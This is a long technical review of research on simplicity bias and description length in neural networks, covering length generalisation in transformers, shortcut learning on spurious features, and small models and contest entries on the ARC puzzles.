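Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to avoid the genetic algorithm by designing a description length that gradient descent can minimise. Their encoding stores weights less precisely where precision doesn't matter, and uses fewer bits when many weights cluster around a few shared values. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer with weights set by hand could be described in about 870 bits and was correct on all the longer test strings. Transformers trained from random weights with the same objective fitted the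 training set, but they needed 2.8 million bits and got only 60.4% of the longer strings right. Training without the new objective gave 56.4%, and guessing would give about 50%.

Once again, the general solution scored better on the objective, but training did not find it. Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure on a simpler task to the shared values, which had merged into one broad cluster instead of several tight ones. CompressARC, a small network for solving ARC puzzles, also relies on a form of description length that gradient descent can optimise.

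### Short programs inside transformers

Making a transformer larger doesn't reliably make it generalise to longer inputs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, describe a 2021 study of models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters. None of them could add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, although training on 30-digit numbers could enable a model to add 60-digit ones.

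One proposed explanation uses RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to a transformer's operations. In 2023 researchers conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in a variant called RASP-L. A short program in another language isn't enough. In most languages, parity can be computed by a tiny program that reads the string from left to right and flips one bit at every 1, but standard transformers struggle to learn a version that works at all lengths.

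C-RASP is a variant that is easier to analyse. Its central operation counts how many symbols so far meet some condition. For example, a C-RASP program can recognise balanced brackets nested up to four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. In 2025 a group led by Xinting Huang proved that an idealised learner eventually generalises to every length on exactly the languages that C-RASP can express. The learner isn't gradient descent, and the proof doesn't establish how long the training strings must be.

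These results don't show what a trained transformer does internally. To find out, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small trained transformers into programs. The first translation reproduces the whole network and can be enormous. They then deleted every part that made little difference to the output and replaced the remaining tables of numbers with simple instructions where possible. They counted the result as successful if the final program matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

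The transformers were trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. Where a transformer generalised to the longer inputs, program extraction succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages. It failed for all six tasks and languages on which no transformer generalised. In one case, a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent symbol in a string was converted into a program of 16 million lines, which pruning reduced to three. The short program counts each symbol and outputs the one with the highest count.

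This is the most direct evidence so far that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often contain short programs. It doesn't show that training finds the shortest one. For brackets nested up to four deep, the extracted program compares plain counts, but for depths of two and twelve the transformers had learned more complicated versions of the same method. The five generalising networks for which extraction failed may lack a short program, or the method may have missed it. One of them failed because it didn't meet a technical condition required for the translation.

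C-RASP is also an imperfect guide to which tasks transformers can learn. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with experiments, and none of them explained all the results. C-RASP has no efficient way to look something up by its content, so it wrongly predicts that one lookup task is hard for transformers to learn. The task is to repeatedly find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and move to the symbol after it. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that did this on longer inputs than they had seen.

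Across the seven theories, predictions that a task would be hard were right more often than predictions that it would be easy. An "easy" prediction often means only that somebody can build a suitable transformer by hand, as Shaw and colleagues did for parity. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, though, transformers couldn't even fit their training data on parity. Success on longer inputs also depended heavily on how the network represents each symbol's position, and different tasks needed different representations.

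### How long the training strings must be

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) prove a guarantee that covers strings longer than those in training, which the Occam bound does not. Their learner sees the correct label for every string up to some length and returns the simplest rule that fits. They show that no other learner can guarantee success on all rules up to a given complexity using shorter training strings than this one needs.

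A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string while switching between a fixed number of states. A learner could identify any automaton with c states from strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols, which is 18 symbols for a ten-state automaton. Chen and colleagues also give formulas for one-layer C-RASP programs and for a restricted class of two-layer ones.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no such formula exists for two-layer C-RASP in general. If two programs agree on every training string but differ on a longer one, the training strings can't determine which is correct. So the training strings must be long enough to distinguish any two programs up to the given size. If a computer could calculate that length, it could also check whether a program accepts any string at all by trying every string up to that length.

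But a C-RASP program can encode a polynomial equation so that it accepts a string only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. To represent x × y = z, for example, the program accepts strings with some number of x's followed by blocks that each contain one y and as many z's as there are x's. The number of z's then equals the number of x's times the number of y's. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, so no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length either. In the worst case, the length grows faster than any function a computer can evaluate.

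The result carries over to transformers that use more precision for longer inputs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that a sufficient length does exist for real transformers, which work with a fixed number of bits, but that it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For example, a transformer with 20-bit numbers might accept only strings with at least 2^20 (about a million) a's, so no shorter string would distinguish it from a network that rejects everything.

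These are worst cases, and many useful rules can be learned from short strings alone. But even a learner that always finds the simplest rule can't, in general, calculate whether its training strings are long enough.

### Toy languages and chosen building blocks

So far, researchers have tested exact MDL training only on very small problems. Each of Abudy and colleagues' searches used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours to optimise networks that take at most a few thousand bits to describe. Their gradient-descent experiments, by contrast, took less than an hour on a personal computer. Artificial languages also have exact rules, so a perfect solution exists and researchers can recognise it. Toy English tests only word order, and its sentences don't have to make sense.

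The results also depend on which building blocks have short descriptions in the chosen code. The hand-built stack relies on a unit that takes remainders after division by 3, and both research groups added that function to the search specifically for the bracket task. Without it, a network would have to build the same operation from simpler parts, which would lengthen the correct solution and could make an approximation score better under MDL. Transformers also make some operations easier than others. They can easily look up a symbol by its content, which takes a long program in C-RASP, but most of them fail at parity, which a recurrent network can compute with a single bit of memory.

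## Experiments where the simplest solution is a shortcut

In the nested-bracket test, the search replaced a correct network with a shorter, flawed one because 500 strings contained too little evidence against the flawed network. Image classifiers can fail in a similar way. Camels usually appear in photographs of deserts, so a network can learn to recognise them by the sand and then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) cites this standard example.

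Large models also learn shortcuts. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, recognised a water ouzel, a river bird, by the surrounding water. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image editor to give each photograph 20 new backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on average, but it hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Some of the drop may come from the editing itself. On ordinary photographs, only about 9% of CLIP's errors came from the background, while nearly half came from confusing similar-looking things, such as two species of ape.

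*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more extreme test that Shah and colleagues built in 2020. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify every image correctly, but every network relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change the answer. Larger networks and extra regularization didn't reduce this reliance.

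### How much data it takes to leave a shortcut

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum description length (MDL) sum to predict which feature a network will rely on. The number of bits needed to describe a rule is fixed, while the number needed to correct its mistakes grows with N, the number of training examples.

Suppose a network has to sort birds into water birds and land birds. The rule "water in the background means water bird" takes 50 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time. Recording which labels it gets wrong takes another 0.469 bits per label on average. A rule based on the bird's body takes 500 bits and is always right. For N examples, the shortcut takes 50 + 0.469N bits in total, so the body rule needs fewer bits only after about 960 examples.

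With fewer than about 94 examples, listing the labels at one bit each gives a shorter description than using either rule. As the data grows, an ideal MDL learner would therefore go from memorisation to the shortcut and then to the true rule. Putting more weight on simplicity delays the last switch. If each bit of the rule counted double, the learner would need about 1,920 examples to switch to the true rule.

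The threshold also depends heavily on how often the shortcut fails in training:

| Shortcut's accuracy in training | Bits to correct each label | Examples before the true rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.881 | about 510 |
| 90% | 0.469 | about 960 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 5,570 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 39,400 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

Shah's images belong in the last row. The digit always predicted the label correctly, so more data of the same kind, however much, would not have led an MDL learner to use the vehicle.

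More data can also hurt generalization. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong, so that encoding N labels with the true rule takes 500 + 0.61N bits, and a 3,500-bit rule can predict every label, errors included, from quirks of the places where the photographs were taken. After about 4,920 examples, the 3,500-bit rule gives the shorter encoding, but it will fail on photographs from anywhere else. Marty and colleagues conclude that a learner may rely on the true rule only within a certain range of dataset sizes, and that limiting the data can sometimes keep it within that range.

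The experiments tested these predictions on small networks trained to classify whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one version, the digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time. In another, the colour alone did not predict the label and 15% of the labels were wrong, but a column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 random patterns. A network that memorised the patterns could use them to determine which label the colour indicated, and so predict every label.

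To estimate how many bits each rule takes to describe, the experimenters trained separate networks on images in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra bits needed to encode the labels while each network was still learning. They then trained new networks on the full images and shuffled one feature at a time to see which mattered most. As the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape in the first version and from shape to the memorised patterns in the second. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. With noisier colours, the switch to shape happened at a smaller training set, and a larger set of patterns delayed the switch away from shape. The real networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal learner switches all at once.

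This is good evidence that the size of the dataset affects which rule a network learns. It is weaker evidence that networks minimise description length, because the experimenters measured a rule's length by how quickly the same kind of network learned it. The result could just mean that how fast a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use when both are available. The method also requires training many networks, so the experimenters tried it only on a simple design and small images.

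### Shortcuts that fit every example

Yang, Li and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. In their example of length generalisation, a learner lists 01 and 0011 instead of counting 0s and 1s. The list is a shortcut by this definition whenever it is shorter than the counting rule. Another example uses networks of points joined by lines. Two marked points lie on opposite sides of a single ring in every positive training example, and on separate rings in every negative one. The rule "the marked points are connected" classifies all of these correctly and is simpler than measuring the distance round the ring, but it fails when the points are close together on the same ring.

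By this definition, the background rule for birds plus a list of its exceptions is a shortcut if the two together take less than 500 bits. The rule alone isn't a shortcut, because it gets a tenth of the training labels wrong. With the list, a learner can fit its training data perfectly and still rely mainly on the background.

The definition also explains why the network that could read its full working did so badly on long arithmetic problems. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that if such a learner finds a rule shorter than any rule that fits the training data using the current subproblem alone, it must get some subproblem from its training wrong when that subproblem appears by itself. If it got them all right, its rule would also fit the data using the current subproblem alone, so it couldn't be shorter than every rule that does.

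The experimenters then planted six shortcuts in the working to test whether the networks would use them. In one case, a value that appeared deep in the working always equalled the final answer during training. The network with the full view got every ordinary test problem right. When the experimenters broke the link, it got only 7% right and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time, while the network that saw only the current subproblem got 87.3% right. Across all six shortcuts, with the link broken, the network with the full view scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the network that saw only the current subproblem scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

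Restricting the input helped a lot, but the experimenters had placed each shortcut outside the input that the restricted network received. A network with fewer parameters or a shorter description could still have used the planted value, and copying it would probably have been the simplest thing to learn.

### Varying the preference for simplicity

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, varied networks' simplicity bias by changing their activation function. Most networks use ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, or a similar function. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had identified ReLU as a major source of simplicity bias. The 2025 paper replaced it with a curve made of about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from random weights with the curve fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted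 the curve to improve results on held-out data. The researchers measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training inputs.

On ordinary image classification, the learned curves barely improved accuracy, and some came out looking like GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU already in wide use. The researchers also tested four domains where they expected the bias to do harm:

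- **Regression.** When networks had to output the class of an image as a number instead of choosing from a list, learned curves clearly improved accuracy. More accurate networks also computed more complex functions.
- **Tables.** On 16 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no tests. Learned curves closed the gap. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, and for some it was low.
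- **Shortcuts.** On collages like Shah's but with ten classes, ReLU networks identified the photographs no better than chance. A learned curve could shift a network toward either half of the image, but with enough training it returned mainly to the digit.
- **Arithmetic.** On addition modulo 27, networks with learned curves reached high test accuracy about ten times faster, with almost no grokking delay. One curve trained on 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

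These gains show that the standard bias isn't always best, but they don't show that short rules are bad. Modular addition has a very short program. The activation functions learned for it were wave-shaped, which suits the circle method, so they probably made a short rule easier to express. The collage result also depended on information from the researchers about which half of the image mattered. To get an activation function that favoured photographs, Teney and colleagues tuned it on held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label.

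The choice of optimiser also affects the bias. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that trains large networks faster. In a simplified setting, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. The researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra pixel whose position gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent was more accurate than Muon on digits without it. When the pixel was bright, it became the strongest pattern, and Muon was more accurate.

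In another of their experiments, the preference for simple solutions led to a more general one. A network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven different codes and had to produce the matching outputs through seven different channels. It trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of code and channel. With gradient descent, the network learned one shared mapping that also worked for the other 35. With a simplified form of Muon, it fitted the training data just as well but memorised each combination separately and failed on the rest. The shared layer was large enough to memorise everything in both cases, so capacity doesn't explain the difference.

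Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, ran similar tests on CLIP. They smoothed its activation functions, or rescaled its internal signals in versions where smoothing wasn't possible, which made it rely more on coarse patterns than on fine detail. They then trained it further on CIFAR-10 and tested it on two newer image sets with the same classes. For one version of CLIP, a stronger bias toward coarse patterns raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.3% on one set and from 86.0% to 87.2% on the other. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, another version's score rose from 27.5 to 30.9 with a little smoothing and fell back to 27.8 with more.

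The same change made CLIP easier to fool deliberately. As the bias grew stronger, accuracy fell from 41% to 27% under a common attack that makes tiny changes to the pixels to cause a mistake. Accuracy also fell under most of the other attacks that calculate their changes from the network's gradients. Chang and colleagues suggest that resisting such attacks takes a more complicated boundary between classes. If so, the best amount of simplicity depends on which unfamiliar inputs the network will be given.

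A case from particle physics is more favourable to simplicity. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) trained networks to tell whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, started from a gluon or a W boson. Training also penalised some networks if their answer changed when the jet was recalculated as a moving observer would see it, since the same laws of physics apply to that observer. By two measures of how sharply the loss changes with the weights, the penalised network was about a tenth as complex as the unpenalised one. A smaller network could also learn to imitate the penalised network more closely than the unpenalised one.

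Networks trained with and without the penalty were both about 94% accurate on the original task. When Z bosons replaced the W bosons, the penalised networks scored 78.4% and the unpenalised ones 76.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. With top quarks, the scores were 54.1% and 52.6%, not much better than guessing. The penalty raised the chance that a network ranked a random pair of jets correctly from 42% to 53%. It therefore stopped the networks from relying on a pattern that had become misleading, but they learned little else that helped.

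The penalty also contained knowledge of physics, so the result doesn't show that a general preference for simple functions would have helped. Glowacki argues that small networks can represent these simpler functions but can't learn them in training. On that view, training a large network with a suitable penalty and then compressing it is better than starting with a small one.

### Whether the data is at fault

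One reply is that these shortcuts come from flawed data rather than from a preference for simplicity. If every camel in the training photographs stands on sand, the photographs are consistent with "camel" meaning either the animal or the desert, and a preference for complicated rules wouldn't settle which. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) similarly suggests that language models' shortcuts may result from an ambiguous task rather than being an inevitable result of the models' design. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes robots' shortcuts to training datasets that each contain little variety and differ greatly from one another, so that irrelevant details of a scene indicate which task the robot should perform.

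The reply is right about Shah's images, where both halves predicted the label perfectly, but it works less well when the training data contains exceptions that rule out the shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs, on 1,000 examples labelled +1 or −1. One input always equalled the label. Another was ten times as large but matched the label's sign only 90% of the time, and 298 more were random noise. The model got every training example right. On data where the large input matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy fell below 40%, although using the reliable input alone would have given a perfect score.

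Puli and colleagues trace this to the standard training loss, which pushes a linear model toward the smallest weights that separate all the examples by a given margin. A large input needs only a small weight to have a large effect. The model used the large input for most of the examples and memorised the hundred or so exceptions from their random noise. An explicit penalty on the squares of the weights didn't prevent this. The correct rule needs only one nonzero weight, so under most codes it would have the shortest description. The preference for small weights caused the failure here, much as it did with the LSTM that needed large weights to count reliably.

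If the training objective leads models to use shortcuts, changing it should help. Puli and colleagues designed losses that start to rise again when an example's score passes a threshold, which encourages the model to be equally confident about every example. A model that relies on a shortcut is more confident about the examples that fit it, so these losses discourage that reliance. They reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks without needing shortcut labels. The approach assumes that some reliable feature fully determines the label, which isn't true of every task.

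Raising the learning rate, the size of each training step, can have a similar effect. Barsbey and colleagues used training sets in which between 2.5% and 10% of the examples contradicted the shortcut. With larger steps, networks relied less on the shortcut and kept more of their accuracy when the experimenters removed some of their units. The proposed reason is that large steps quickly make a network overconfident, so the examples that contradict the shortcut produce very large losses and dominate the next updates. The networks that generalised better were also easier to compress, as expected if a network that relies on the true feature doesn't have to store exceptions.

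Making a network smaller does not always prevent it from learning a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that very large networks are more prone to shortcuts because they can memorise the examples that don't fit. But Puli and colleagues' linear model had fewer parameters than training examples and still took the shortcut. When a shortcut fits every training example, there are no exceptions to memorise, so limiting the room for them can't push a network toward the true rule, and a network too small for the true rule can learn only the shortcut.

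If the data is at fault, the remedy is to collect or create examples in which the intended feature and the shortcut give different answers. In the bird example, raising the share of exceptions from 1% to 10% cuts the number of examples needed from about 5,570 to 960. More photographs with the same proportions would help only if the shortcut sometimes failed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) lists other useful kinds of data, including examples from several settings and pairs in which a small change to the input changes the correct answer.

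Pretraining on varied data could also make the true rule easier to learn, as Marty and colleagues suggest, because the network would already have learned part of it. But it evidently doesn't stop models from relying on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that 15 large models for answering questions about images often relied on misleading cues. Further training on synthetic examples helped them with cues they hadn't met before, but it made their overall performance worse. One likely reason is that backgrounds are often informative. A blurry shape on a river is more likely to be a water bird, and a model that ignores the river loses that evidence.

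## Small models and small budgets on the ARC puzzles

In Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the rule changes with every puzzle, so a shortcut learned from one puzzle seldom helps with the next. An image classifier that relies on backgrounds, by contrast, faces the same task every time. Researchers have tried to solve ARC puzzles with networks of 76,000 parameters and with some of the largest language models, so the results give some idea of the effects of a small model or a small budget.

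### The puzzles and the contest

Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by shrinking a large object and giving it the colour of some scattered dots. The solver gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the matching output, with every cell correct. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the rules assume only what children know by about the age of four, such as what counts as an object. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format, and at least two untrained members of the public solved each one.

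ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) sets out the limits for ARC-AGI-2. An entry runs without internet access on four L4 GPUs, each with 24 gigabytes of memory, and has twelve hours for 240 hidden puzzles. That averages three minutes per puzzle, or twelve minutes of one GPU's time. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* values the computing at $50 for 120 puzzles, about 42 cents each. Half of the hidden puzzles determine the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other half, the private set, determine the winner.

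These rules limit only how a system runs. A team can use any amount of computing beforehand, or start from a language model that someone else trained at enormous expense. A high score in the contest is therefore weak evidence about whether constraints during training produce general strategies. Models that start from random weights and learn from little besides the puzzles are a better test.

### Compressing one puzzle at a time

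The early ARC solvers were programs rather than neural networks. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) recounts that the leading entries of 2020 to 2022 mostly tried all possible short programs until one reproduced the example pairs. This kind of brute-force search eventually reached 40% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, kept the preference for short programs but replaced the search with gradient descent. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights on each puzzle and never sees another one. It treats the puzzle as data to compress, with the missing answer left blank:

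1. The program draws a block of random numbers, from a distribution that training can adjust.
2. The network turns these numbers into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing one.
3. The loss adds up two costs in bits. One is the cost of specifying the random numbers, which is zero for plain noise and grows as training moves the distribution away from that. The other is the cost of correcting the network's predictions of the known cells.
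4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and the distribution to reduce the total, and repeats this 2,000 times.

The loss does not include the missing grid. Liao and Gu expect a short description of the known grids to contain the puzzle's rule, which then determines the missing grid.

Much of the network's ability to solve the puzzles comes from its design. Rotating the input numbers rotates the output with them, and the same holds for reflections, swapped colours and reordered pairs. If red matters more than blue in a puzzle, that information therefore has to come from the random numbers, which takes extra bits. Other layers are suited to grids, such as one that shifts everything by one cell.

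CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes on each. An ordinary image network, trained only on the example pairs of the puzzle it was solving, solved 0.75%. The two networks differ in both objective and design, so the comparison can't show how much the pressure for short descriptions contributed. Liao and Gu also built some of what they learned from the training puzzles into CompressARC's layers, which may partly explain why it did better on those puzzles, solving 34.75%.

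The loss also leaves out the network's weights, on the grounds that the other two terms make up most of the program. That seems unlikely given the network's size. At 16 bits each, its 76,000 weights take about 1.2 million bits, while eight grids of the largest size take only about 24,000 bits written out cell by cell. Unless the weights compress extremely well, the whole program is much longer than the puzzle. CompressARC is therefore a looser test of MDL than the networks that learned formal languages, whose code length included every weight. Its symmetry probably matters more than the bit count suggests, because weights that treat every pair and colour alike can't easily store one particular grid.

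### Refining an answer with a tiny network

A second line of work runs small networks repeatedly. It began in 2025 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters in two networks, one updating quickly and the other slowly, a design loosely inspired by the brain. HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize analysed the model and found that the two-speed design hardly mattered (summarised in *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025). Replacing it with an ordinary network lowered the score only from 39.0% to 35.7%. Most of the gain came from an outer loop, which raised accuracy from 19% to 39% by feeding the model's previous state back in and training it to improve its answer each time.

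Jolicoeur-Martineau's own Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the loop and drops most of the rest. It has a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters, which works with the question, a current answer and a working memory. The network updates the working memory six times and then uses it to revise the answer. Three such cycles make one round, and the model can go through 16 rounds, applying its two layers 336 times in total to produce an answer. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

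TRM tests limits on parameters and data, but hardly limits compute, since training it for ARC took around three days on four H100s, which are powerful data-centre GPUs. The best evidence that its small size helps comes from Sudoku, where it trained on many shuffled versions of 1,000 very hard puzzles and was tested on 423,000 new ones. The two-layer version solved 87.4% of the new puzzles, compared with 79.5% for a four-layer version that repeated its updates half as often to keep the total arithmetic about the same. Adding capacity by putting several alternative subnetworks in each layer also made generalisation much worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger versions overfitted because there was so little data, but has no theory to support this.

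The best restriction still depended on the task. Replacing attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer choose which cells to combine, with fixed connections between cells raised the Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4%. The same change cut the ARC-AGI-1 score from 44.6% to 29.6%, and the model solved no mazes. The change simplified the network for Sudoku but added capacity for ARC, where 30-by-30 grids increased its size from 7 million to 19 million parameters.

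### Where the small models' scores come from

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, analysed a trained TRM that ARC Prize had released. The standard procedure runs the model on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and takes the most common answer. The model scored 40.00% this way and 29.25% with a single pass over the original puzzle, so about a quarter of the result came from voting.

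The loop contributed much less when the trained model was run. The model scored 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% after the last. Repetition may still have helped during training, since the network learned to improve its answer at every step, but the trained model mostly solved a puzzle on the first step or not at all.

TRM also learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, called an embedding. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the model the embedding of a different puzzle, its accuracy fell to zero. They compare the model to a lookup table whose entries are small programs. TRM wasn't trained on the test answers, so it couldn't have stored them. It receives one input grid at a time, without the example pairs, and the embedding is its only source of information about the rule. So it must have learned each rule during training, from the example pairs of the same puzzles it was tested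 on, and it can't solve a new puzzle without more training.

In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) kept the evaluation puzzles out of the main training. They trained TRM on the 400 training puzzles alone, then adapted a fresh copy to each evaluation puzzle. TRM's best score was 37.50%, compared with 19.63% without the main training. They ran the same tests on VARC, an image model with 18 million parameters, which scored 40.00% with the main training and 35.50% without it.

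VARC's 35.50% counts against the idea that CompressARC generalises because it is small or because it compresses. Both networks started from random weights and learned from one puzzle at a time, but VARC solved far more puzzles with over 200 times as many parameters and no explicit penalty on description length. VARC was helped by training on rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle, which taught it symmetries that are built into CompressARC, and by running for about half an hour per puzzle on a faster GPU. Even so, learning from so little data did not require a network as small as CompressARC.

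Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also varied the amount of training on each evaluation puzzle. Showing the model about 20 times as many examples raised the score in every comparison, typically by 5 or 6 percentage points. For TRM, it also raised the compute for 400 puzzles from at most 14 GPU-hours to about 150. They ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences are unreliable, but nothing in their results suggests that cutting this part of the training compute led either model to a more general method. More training before this stage helped TRM in every comparison but VARC in only half.

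A small network can also memorise its training puzzles. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced TRM's separate answer and working memory with a single state made of running averages of the network's outputs. Some parts of the state hold only the latest output, while others average over dozens of earlier ones, and the model takes its answer from the half that averages over more outputs. Without the averaging, the network solved 99.3% of its Sudoku training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones. With it, the network solved 95.6% of the training puzzles and 91.2% of new ones.

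Both versions had about 5 million parameters and did the same amount of arithmetic, so size can't explain the 36-point gap. Slowing the route from the latest output to the answer evidently made memorising harder, and Glass and colleagues think TRM's separate answer state had the same effect. But it didn't fully protect TRM, whose accuracy on new puzzles in their runs peaked at 88.3% and ended at 77.3%, while its training accuracy kept rising.

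Running the simplified model for more rounds also helped. On Sudoku it scored 85.1% with 8 rounds, 91.2% with 16, the number used in training, and 96.7% with 64. A method that keeps working towards a solution should ideally improve like this, but the released TRM behaved quite differently on ARC. The simplified model scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 score beats TRM's published score by less than one puzzle out of 120.

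The loop may not be essential for ARC. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU. It predicts the grids as a sequence of symbols, as a language model predicts text, and scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as TRM. Like TRM, it learns an embedding for each puzzle and trains on the evaluation puzzles with the answers hidden. A model can evidently match TRM's results closely with far less training compute, though this one did not score higher.

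Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, an evolutionary search for the programs that best compress a puzzle. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search, which uses no neural network. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, nearly twice TRM's score on the same set. It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time each, at a cost of $0.000035. AlexNot therefore tests tight limits on description length and running time together, but its pattern detectors supply knowledge that a network would have to learn.

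AlexNot reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard when combined with NVARC, the network that won the 2025 contest. Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of 28.96% for the released NVARC model alone, but the gain is uncertain because they found that identical runs typically differ by about 2 points.

### Large models on small hardware

NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle. It is a language model of about 4 billion parameters that its developers trained further on synthetic puzzles, and it trains again on each hidden puzzle during the contest. A year later the winning score was 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen achieved it under the team name Fields Model, and that four teams passed ARC Prize's 85% target. Chen's system reached its score on a small running budget, but the rules put no limit on earlier training,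 so the score doesn't show that the system also learned on a small budget.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that came close, which compressed a large model to fit on the contest's four GPUs. It started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters by Frieder's count. At 16 bits each, the parameters would take 352 gigabytes of memory, and the GPUs have 96 in total. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains hundreds of small subnetworks and uses only a few at a time. Frieder deleted some of these experts, stored the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. Several copies of it then write and test programs for each puzzle, and another process inspects and revises their answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

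Nguyen and Trinh, who put the same model at 125 billion parameters, deleted experts to free memory for the model's intermediate results, which grow as it reasons. Cutting the experts from 512 to 296 per layer, together with more compact storage, made room for 3.6 times as many intermediate results. The model could then run more attempts at once and do more reasoning within the time limit. They rejected many compressed versions because compression reduced accuracy, and their final entry scored 56.67%. Neither entry comes with a score for the uncompressed model under the same procedure, so the effect of compression on the scores is unknown.

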